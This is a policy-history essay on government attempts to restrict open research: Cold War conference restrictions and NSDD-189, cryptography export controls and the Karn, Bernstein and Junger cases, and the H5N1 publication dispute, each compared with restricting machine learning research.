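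The largest intervention came in August 1982, at a San Diego symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE). The night before the symposium's conference on laser communications and infrared optics opened, the society's officers received a Commerce Department telegram warning that some talks might break export rules. The Defense Department then had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn. At the last minute, officials ordered one author, University of Massachusetts physicist Hajime Sakai, not to present two papers. Sakai told Ackland and Atlas, in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, that everything in them was in the open literature or came from his group's own experiment.

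Counts of the withdrawn papers differ. Ackland and Atlas gave more than 90 out of about 500. A list by Robert Park of the American Physical Society, later printed by the National Academies, has 100 out of 700. Other reports at the time put the number at nearly 150, but officials seem to have cleared many of those later for the published proceedings. About 100 is a fair figure, which means the society lost between a seventh and a fifth of its programme.

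The papers were not classified, so the government had to rely on weaker powers. The Commerce Department invoked the export regulations. The Defense Department could pressure researchers with government funding, but in 1982 it was still considering a rule that would let it review its grantees' manuscripts in sensitive areas before publication. Justice Department lawyers doubted how far such powers went. They had advised that the technical data rules for arms exports were so broad that they could apply to people with no connection to any dangerous conduct abroad.

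Organisers adapted by closing some meetings. Park's list includes a 1984 aeronautics conference in Palm Springs closed to foreigners, and a conference on composite materials, sponsored by the Defense Department and NASA, that admitted only US citizens. *AAAS Survey*, a report on scientific societies' attendance policies, describes societies that held open meetings as well as meetings on sensitive subjects for US residents only. The closed meetings kept out British and Japanese scientists as well as Soviet ones.

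### What the Corson panel found

By then, senior officials were describing the threat in strong terms. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's collection network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the problem with partial funding from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF). A subpanel received secret intelligence and wrote a classified version of its findings.

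In 1982 a National Academies panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually known as the Corson report. The panel agreed with officials that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of the loss had damaged national security. But among the cases that had done serious harm, it "was shown no documented examples" that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It blamed legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trading by individuals and companies, and resale through third countries.

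According to the panel, Soviet forces gained little from American papers in the short run because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and Soviet secrecy kept new science from reaching them. Papers also leave out most of the practical know-how needed to make things. A visitor usually picks that up by working in a laboratory for months, so the panel worried more about long research visits than about conferences. It singled out microelectronics, where university projects increasingly produced manufacturing "recipes" along with the physics.

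The lack of documented cases is weak evidence on its own, since a Soviet engineer who learned something useful from an American paper would have left the CIA nothing to document. But the agencies that wanted tighter controls had every reason to show the panel their best cases, and they could not produce one. The panel also warned that the Soviet effort was growing and that it might need to revise its own judgement. *Controls on Sensitive Research* reports that the Defense Department later said the Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees gave researchers collection directives before sending them to Western conferences. This is evidence of what the visitors were told to look for, but not of what they brought back.

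The panel also thought controls would harm the United States more than the Soviet Union. If officials could stop a talk the night before, good researchers would avoid the fields that mattered most to defence. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", its term for staying ahead by doing better research. It pointed to the early 1950s, when the free circulation of information about transistors helped to build the American electronics industry. This argument depends on the panel's stated assumption that American industry could turn new science into products faster than its adversaries could.

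### Four conditions for a restriction

The panel recommended leaving every field of university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
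- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Few fields met the panel's criteria. Research on monoclonal antibodies moved quickly but offered no obvious military advance. Aerodynamic design mattered to the military, but the field was mature and changed too slowly to give the Soviet Union a sudden gain. The panel's main example of a field that might meet the criteria was one part of microelectronics.

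Where research met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed two limits, both written into the grant or contract. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project, though not from the campus or its courses. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to suggest changes but could not require them. The panel advised against using export rules for such government-funded work, because researchers under a contract at least know in advance that their results may be sensitive. It also doubted that the National Security Agency's voluntary review scheme for cryptography papers would suit other fields.

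### The directive of 1985

The White House (1983) ordered a government-wide study of technology transfer, meant to lead to a presidential directive. On 21 September 1985 Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which cites the Corson panel's finding that open science was a minor source of technology losses. The text, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is just over a page long.

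The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The results of this research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they must decide whether to classify a project before they award the money. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

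The panel had left room for limits short of classification, but Reagan's directive allowed restrictions on research only through classification or statute. To stop a talk like Sakai's, officials would have had to classify the work beforehand or find a law that let them intervene.

Scientists were relieved by NSDD-189. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was warier and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The loophole was probably the exception for statutes, because Congress had passed the export control laws that Commerce relied on in 1980. The directive therefore offered limited protection until Commerce changed its regulations. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* reports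 that university groups thought the wording of Commerce's first drafts violated NSDD-189, and a lawyer at Hewlett-Packard complained that one clause made corporate research subject to undefined "national security considerations".

The Defense Department kept a 1984 directive that lets it withhold some unclassified technical data. NSDD-189 did not guarantee anyone a place in a project. Agres reported in *U.S. Disinvites Soviets From Ocean Research* that Reagan later barred the Soviet Union from an international ocean drilling programme after it had accepted an invitation.

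### Is NSDD-189 still in force?

The directive's principles still appear to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) states that they "largely govern federal research policy today". JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2024 that they remained valid.

No one appears to have formally proposed revoking or rewriting NSDD-189. Those who want tighter rules have mostly left it alone and restricted who may receive federal money or work with recipients. The House Select Committee on China has pressed for such limits, and its *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* lists those the Pentagon adopted, including a ban on fundamental research awards to companies on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology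 Strategy*, published in August 2026, includes the same ban and does not mention NSDD-189.

In July 2026 the NSF, which had previously decided case by case, also announced a full ban on working with listed institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, proposed a much broader rule in May. Since 2011 a law called the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. The OMB rule would in effect extend that ban to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

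The OMB rule is on hold. The NSF had planned to align its own grants with the rule but has dropped the plan for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). A temporary spending law blocks the rule (AIP, 2026, *The Week of Nov 23, 2026*), so the block may not last.

A ban on collaborators is hard to reconcile with a directive that forbids restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified research. The Pentagon's 1286 list is based on a statute, so it fits the directive's exception. The OMB rule would need similar support from Congress, or the administration would have to treat the directive as a policy that it may override. Neither approach would give the government power over research published without federal money, which includes most machine learning research at companies.

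### Does the parallel hold?

In 1980, U.S. officials wanted to stop Soviet scientists from hearing American talks, whereas the NeurIPS rule of 2026 stops blocked institutions from presenting their own work.

The Corson panel saw a net flow of scientific information from the United States to the Soviet Union, because American science was generally ahead. But China and the United States now contribute about equally to ICLR when credit for joint papers is divided, so if the conference shut out Chinese scientists, as the American Vacuum Society did, it would lose about as much research as if it shut out Americans. Most published machine learning methods would also fail the panel's fourth condition, since a Chinese laboratory could often have produced them.

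In 1980, keeping scientists out of a meeting could at least delay their access to the research, because they might have waited months for the proceedings, and some meetings published none. Preprints now go online months before a conference, so an official who objected to a talk the night before would be far too late.

It is less clear whether control of the frontier has spread. The panel noted that the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some dual-use fields because companies were doing the research for commercial markets. Today many universities and companies publish capable models, but only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones, and they keep many of their methods private. These methods are the closest modern equivalent of the manufacturing recipes that worried the panel, and restricting conferences would barely affect them.

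Two other differences between the Soviet Union and China strengthen the case for restrictions. The panel was reassured that papers do not convey know-how, but a machine learning paper often comes with code and weights that another laboratory can run the same day. The panel also relied on Soviet weapons design being slow, whereas the PLA buys AI from civilian universities and private companies. JASON listed China's military-civil fusion and the military importance of commercial technology among the main changes since 1985. The panel's finding that open science leaked little of military value concerned the Soviet Union and cannot simply be applied to China.

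## What did export controls on cryptography achieve?

Between 1977 and 2000, American officials tried in several ways to hold back cryptography, the science of secret writing. They did not stop researchers from publishing ciphers, but they did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, and the weak versions they allowed abroad still endangered internet users in 2015. Under one scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed cryptography papers. The Corson panel doubted that other fields could copy it.

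The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the government's worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency would struggle to break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. A new theoretical result could also shorten the working life of American encoding machines, which stayed in service for decades. In 1982 some dated from soon after the Second World War.

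### Pressure on researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea behind a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. The NSA had regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history it released in 2009.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' association, warning that cryptography papers at a coming symposium might expose the association and the authors to prosecution under arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, the session at Cornell University on 10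 October featured work by Hellman and his students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle. Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action.

Officials had stronger legal power over inventors. That same October, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not explain why, for how long, or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

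The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, talk to the NSA about funding. Both had helped invent the RSA cipher. The NSF funded them anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to allow the NSF up to sixty days to review any results that might need classifying. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that language and negotiated different wording.

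### Voluntary review of papers

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay, and would give its reasons as far as it could. Authors could appeal to a committee of five or ignore the requests. Davida, who was a member, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

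By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found a national security problem in two of them, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that by 1996 the agency had made only a few requests for changes, with no apparent lasting effect on academic research. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93 percent (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989). She did not give the total number of papers, so outsiders can't tell how many were not approved.

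These figures leave out authors who dropped a paper or avoided a subject because they expected trouble. The scheme was voluntary, but scientists were under some threat. *Cryptography*, a 1982 television broadcast of The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, noted that Inman, by then at the CIA, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it themselves. Davida told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

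A case from 1989 shows how little the NSA could do about a paper once other people had copies. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software, and Xerox showed it to officials because it wanted a licence to export a program. Company officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper. The agency said it had no record of reviewing it, and Xerox insisted that holding it back was a business decision. A colleague who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites over a computer network. Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore did, but Gilmore faced no criminal charge.

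### Software as a munition

Officials had more power over software because the State Department put encryption programs on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour. Anyone sending one abroad needed an arms export licence.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated for about three years whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in early 1996 without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, apparently within the rules, because the controls did not cover books.

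The main limit on commercial software was the length of the key, the secret number used to encrypt a message. According to the National Research Council, most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the Munitions List unless the State Department transferred them to the Commerce Department's milder controls. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. The 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard, the government's standard for unclassified data, therefore had about 65,000 times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took about eight days on his laboratory's spare computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key.

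American companies could sell strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, or sell the weak version everywhere. Netscape offered both versions, but many Americans used the weak one because it was easier to download. In 1995 officials drafted rules that would let companies export products with keys of up to 64 bits if an authorised third party held copies of the keys.

### Three lawsuits over source code

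In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could, but when he asked about a disk containing the same code, it ruled that the disk was a munition, and Karn sued.

He and two other plaintiffs relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, particularly its rule against prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and they are suspicious of rules that require a licence to speak, because an official can silence a speaker by refusing the licence or not answering the application.

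Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He found that the government objected to what the disk could do, not to any idea on it, so he applied a less strict test, which the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book and the internet. Richey answered that the president had decided the controls were worthwhile, and refused to review that judgement.

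Daniel Bernstein had much more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a method for turning a one-way hash function (easy to compute and very hard to reverse) into a cipher. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department first told him he needed a licence to export the code, his English instructions and even the academic paper about it. In 1995, after he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

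In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court on the West Coast, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because programmers write it for other people to read and a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code. The judges therefore treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint and asked whether it had the three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965: a decision within a short fixed time, prompt court review, and a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed because officials had 90 days to decide on an application but could refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

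The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech. It also distinguished encryption products from scientific ideas, which it thought the government could hardly ever block. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech because almost everyone who downloads it wants to use it rather than discuss it.

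Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security could outweigh that protection, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Richey had declined to require such proof from the government in Karn's case.

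| Case | What the author wanted to release | Ruling on code as speech | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | A disk of code already printed in a book | Assumed to be speech; control upheld (1996) | Dismissed as moot after new rules in 2000 |
| Bernstein | Code and instructions for a cipher | Speech; licence rule an unlawful prior restraint (1999) | Ruling withdrawn; dismissed in 2003 |
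| Junger | Programs for a course website | Speech, but security may outweigh it (2000) | Sent back to the lower court to consider the new rules |

### Why the Supreme Court never ruled

Each time a case neared a final answer, the government changed the rules. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to Commerce in late 1996, while Karn's appeal was pending. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because of the change without deciding the constitutional question. Two years later, in *Karn v. United States Department of State*, a new judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a hearing on whether Karn's disk differed materially from the book for someone who wanted a working program. New rules in January 2000 lifted the restrictions on his code before the court reached an answer, and he let the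 case end. Karn admits in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that this was less satisfying than a victory in court, but says that for practical purposes he got everything he wanted.

Bernstein lost his victory in the same way. At the government's request, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The new rules came out before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that they were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district judge, who had ruled for him three times, held that he no longer had standing to sue. Junger complained, in a message that LinuxSecurity reposted, that the government could get such cases dismissed by promising not to enforce the law as written. Junger's case became the leading precedent on source code, although it applies in only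 a few midwestern and southern states and did not settle whether the controls were lawful.

The same pattern has continued since the encryption cases. A federal appeals court in New York found that a lawyer named Christopher Stagg did not need a licence under arms export rules for what he planned to publish, and dismissed his constitutional challenge as moot (Second Circuit, 2020).

### The relaxation of 1996 to 2000

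In 1996 Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but this did not change the rules much. Commerce's regulations still treated posting encryption code online as an export, unless the author kept foreigners from downloading it. The usual exclusions for published material and fundamental research did not apply to encryption software. Printed code could still be exported freely, although officials reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan.

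Over the next three years Commerce let companies export 56-bit products, at first only if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of the remaining controls. The new rules, published that January (Federal Register, 2000), allowed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits to go to any destination after a government review. Companies could also sell products with longer keys to most private customers abroad. Public source code no longer needed a licence. The *Bernstein* ruling in May 1999 probably hastened the decision, but software companies and their allies in Congress had been pressing for looser controls for years.

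Very little remains of the controls on public code. BIS asks only for an email giving the code's web address, and only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly a cipher that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. The law-firm note *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains that BIS dropped the notice for most other public code. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, which appears to be an older guidance page, still describes the email as necessary for all public source code. A company that builds public code into its own product has to check separately whether the product is controlled.

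### What the controls delayed, and what they cost

The case for the controls rests on intelligence that the government could not describe in public. In Karn's lawsuit an NSA official swore that intercepting foreign communications was "essential to the national defense", and Karn did not dispute it. The agency plausibly gained from the delay. Through most of the 1990s the browsers and office software used outside North America had weak encryption or none, and a foreign ministry that bought ordinary American software got the weak version. Nobody outside the government can say how much this was worth. The controls could not deny strong ciphers to a determined foreign government, since its programmers could type in the code from Schneier's book.

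The commercial cost is also uncertain. The NSA told a reporter, in written answers that appear in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), that it approved over 90 percent of the encryption products referred to it for export licences and that the United States led the world in exporting such technology. The approval rate is weak evidence of a low cost, because a company that expected a refusal would weaken its product first or not apply. Critics also exaggerated. Davida complained in 1989 that America had no encryption products, although the NSA had certified more than 400 by 1986.

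The National Research Council's committee estimated in its main report that American companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars in sales each year because of the controls. By June 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign products with encryption, from 35 countries. Some of these would have existed anyway, but the controls gave their makers customers who wanted encryption stronger than 40 bits. Foreign competition was also predictable, since a 1981 contractor report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had forecast that building powerful ciphers into hardware would cost almost nothing within five to ten years.

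After the export rules ended, web servers kept supporting weak "export-grade" encryption for old foreign browsers, and most operators forgot it was there. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a user and a website could alter their opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the rules had allowed. A bug in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker could then break the key in a few hours on about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the NSA. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on the key exchange that grew out of Diffie and Hellman's work. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without bugs were at risk.

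The export controls probably made it easier for the NSA to eavesdrop on ordinary users for several years, and left those users, including Americans, less secure for even longer. The pressure on researchers achieved almost nothing, since they kept publishing and the agency rarely found a paper it thought needed changing.

### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

Anyone who knows a cipher's algorithm and writes it correctly can run it on any computer, so a cryptography paper was close to the finished product. A machine learning paper usually conveys less, because building a capable model also takes data, many chips and a good deal of engineering. Withholding the paper would therefore deny a rival less than withholding a cipher would have. Governments can control the chips instead, an option they never had with cryptography.

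Model weights are more like Karn's disk. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of the training without paying for it, and running the model takes much less computing than training it did. But the disk only made it more convenient to use a book that foreigners could already read. Weights can be the result of months of computation that a reader of the paper could not repeat, so controlling them before anyone releases them could achieve more than controlling the disk did.

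Conference papers are clearly speech, and even the State Department gave up trying to license Bernstein's. A government licence for machine learning papers would probably fail in court unless it had short deadlines and prompt judicial review, and perhaps even then. Code released with a paper has the First Amendment protection that the Sixth Circuit recognised. Weights are harder to defend as speech because they are billions of numbers that, like object code, nobody reads as text. Researchers do study and modify weights to learn how models work, and a court might give that some protection, but the encryption cases do not settle the question. Those cases also would not help an author whose paper a private conference refuses out of caution about sanctions, because the First Amendment restricts only governments.

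Voluntary review worked tolerably well in cryptography because the field was tiny. In 1982, its few dozen researchers were writing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reviewing them knew the subject well. In 2025, NeurIPS alone received more than 200 times as many submissions.

The controls also had an easier goal than a restriction on military AI would have. The NSA could keep its access as long as most people kept using the encryption that came with their software, even if a few found something better. A government trying to keep a machine learning method from the PLA has to stop a handful of well-funded laboratories that are actively looking for it, and export controls on cryptography never stopped groups like that.

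## What happened when governments tried to hold back biology papers?

In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu. The danger was much clearer than in the cryptography papers that had worried the NSA, because the researchers had made a virus that might be able to start a pandemic. The journals still published both papers within about six months, including the data and methods. Governments have since tried to act earlier, when scientists apply for money or plan an experiment.

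### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Almost all of them caught it from birds. In 2011 scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, showed that it could. Each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use to model infection in people. Experiments that give a microbe a new property are called gain-of-function research, and most are routine and harmless.

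Fouchier announced the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any official had considered whether the public should see it. He said the team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States took notice.

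The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory panel of outside experts. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, since this made a pandemic more likely than many scientists had thought, but it feared that the full papers would let someone else make the virus. It therefore recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the review public on 20 December. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Albert Osterhaus, a member of Fouchier's team, said the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

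### Why redaction did not work

Public health laboratories in countries where H5N1 circulates had good reason to want the missing details, which would have told them which genetic changes to look for in samples from poultry and patients. Redaction therefore made sense only if officials could send the full papers to those laboratories and to nobody else, and no system for doing that existed. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) called the need for one "pressing" and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal.

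American export rules were probably one of those obstacles. Withheld results lose their exemption from these rules, so sending the removed passages to a flu laboratory abroad might have needed a licence.

Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, concluded that redaction was not viable and urged full publication. According to Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, they liked the idea of giving access only to people with a legitimate interest, but thought it would take time and wide consultation to set up. The WHO had already warned, in a December 2011 statement listed in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic preparedness, under which countries share flu viruses. The board came to share part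 of this concern, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be keeping health information to itself.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka's paper appear in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought that neither paper would immediately help someone who wanted to cause harm, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Kawaoka's explanation that the authors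 had shown how close some circulating viruses already were to the altered one.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as dangerous as its natural parent, and that flu surveillance was too slow for data on the mutations to be much use.

The papers may not have changed much. Charatsis infers that the authors mostly adjusted their wording and stressed the value of the work. If so, the board reversed itself because it understood the results better and because its compromise had failed, leaving it to choose between publishing the papers and suppressing them. The majority's one condition was that Fouchier not add information that would help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, but this is weak evidence that the majority was right, because such misuse would be rare and hard to trace.

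### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed the Dutch government's permission. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper, but their only legal tool was export control. The European Union's list of dual-use goods included highly pathogenic bird flu and the technology for producing it, so the government decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export.

Fouchier refused at first, saying "We simply will never apply for an export permit" in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received an unconditional licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June, about a month after *Nature* published Kawaoka's, so the licence can't have delayed it much.

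The Erasmus Medical Center sued anyway, to establish that publishing research did not need a licence. Much of the case depended on the EU's exemption for "basic scientific research", which covers work not directed mainly at a specific practical aim. Fouchier argued that the project was meant to reveal the genetic principles behind airborne spread. The government replied that individual stages of the work had practical objectives even if the overall aim was fundamental. Fouchier had weakened his argument by also promoting the research as a way to improve vaccines and surveillance.

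In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", that judges should read exemptions strictly, and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. It also rejected the argument that the paper used only methods already in the public domain, because the team had made new choices and got new results. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but thought preventing the spread of weapons mattered more.

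Under this reading, the exemption covers very little research, because most experiments have some concrete goal along the way. A machine learning paper that sets out to beat an earlier benchmark result would also fail the test. Such papers rarely need the exemption, but only because few machine learning methods are on the EU's list.

The ruling would also have created a lot of paperwork. Charatsis cites a European Society for Virology estimate that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. But the ruling would not have covered every dangerous virus. Fouchier planned to study H7N9, another bird flu, which had infected 135 people in China and killed 43 by the time of the ruling. H7N9 was not on the EU's list, so he would not need a licence to publish that work.

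In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence at all. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and lost nothing except legal fees, so in the court's view there had never been a case to hear. Other questions also remained open, such as whether a journal's editor might count as an exporter as well as the author, and whether a paper in a Dutch journal might still need a licence because foreigners can read it online.

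The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences write a biosecurity code of conduct, told Arms Control Law that the common view was that researchers still had to apply for a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the rule would first have to refuse to apply and go to court, risking prosecution. Even the legal status of conference talks was unclear, and before the judgment Fouchier had stopped discussing the disputed details. In a presentation that August, *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015) listed the "lack of clarity" about the legal basis for such licences as a continuing problem.

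The Royal Academy had proposed a small permanent board to advise scientists on such research from the start. The government declined, and the Academy complained of "the same uncertainty as before", according to Erasmus Magazine. The European Commission (2021) later issued guidance on export controls for researchers, but it is not binding. The Netherlands had also adopted a voluntary code in 2007, but it had not settled the matter either. Fouchier had been on its advisory board and used the code when planning the H5N1 work. Van der Bruggen saw no contradiction in this, because the code was written to make scientists think about misuse and did not tell them which experiments to avoid.

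### Moving control to funding and laboratories

The NSABB concluded from the affair that officials should deal with dangerous research early, since a finished manuscript leaves them few good options. On 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began, the US government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the projects they funded. It covered seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, on any of 15 named pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities similar duties. Funders and researchers could now agree on safety measures and how to communicate the results before there was anything to publish.

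Laboratory accidents soon changed the debate. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and staff discovered forgotten samples of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began sending proposals involving possible pandemic pathogens to a review panel. As officials worried more about leaks, it mattered less whether journals printed the results, because withholding a paper does not prevent an accident.

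In 2024 the Biden administration merged these rules into one policy that covered more pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy within 120 days. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

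The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the lists and applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. It defines dangerous work as work that has one of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent spread, escape immunity or infect new hosts, and that could have serious consequences for society. Agencies may not fund such work. If a project could lead to one of these outcomes, they may fund it only after a single independent body has reviewed both the project and a plan to prevent that outcome. A scientist or university that fails to report dangerous work can lose its current federal money and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

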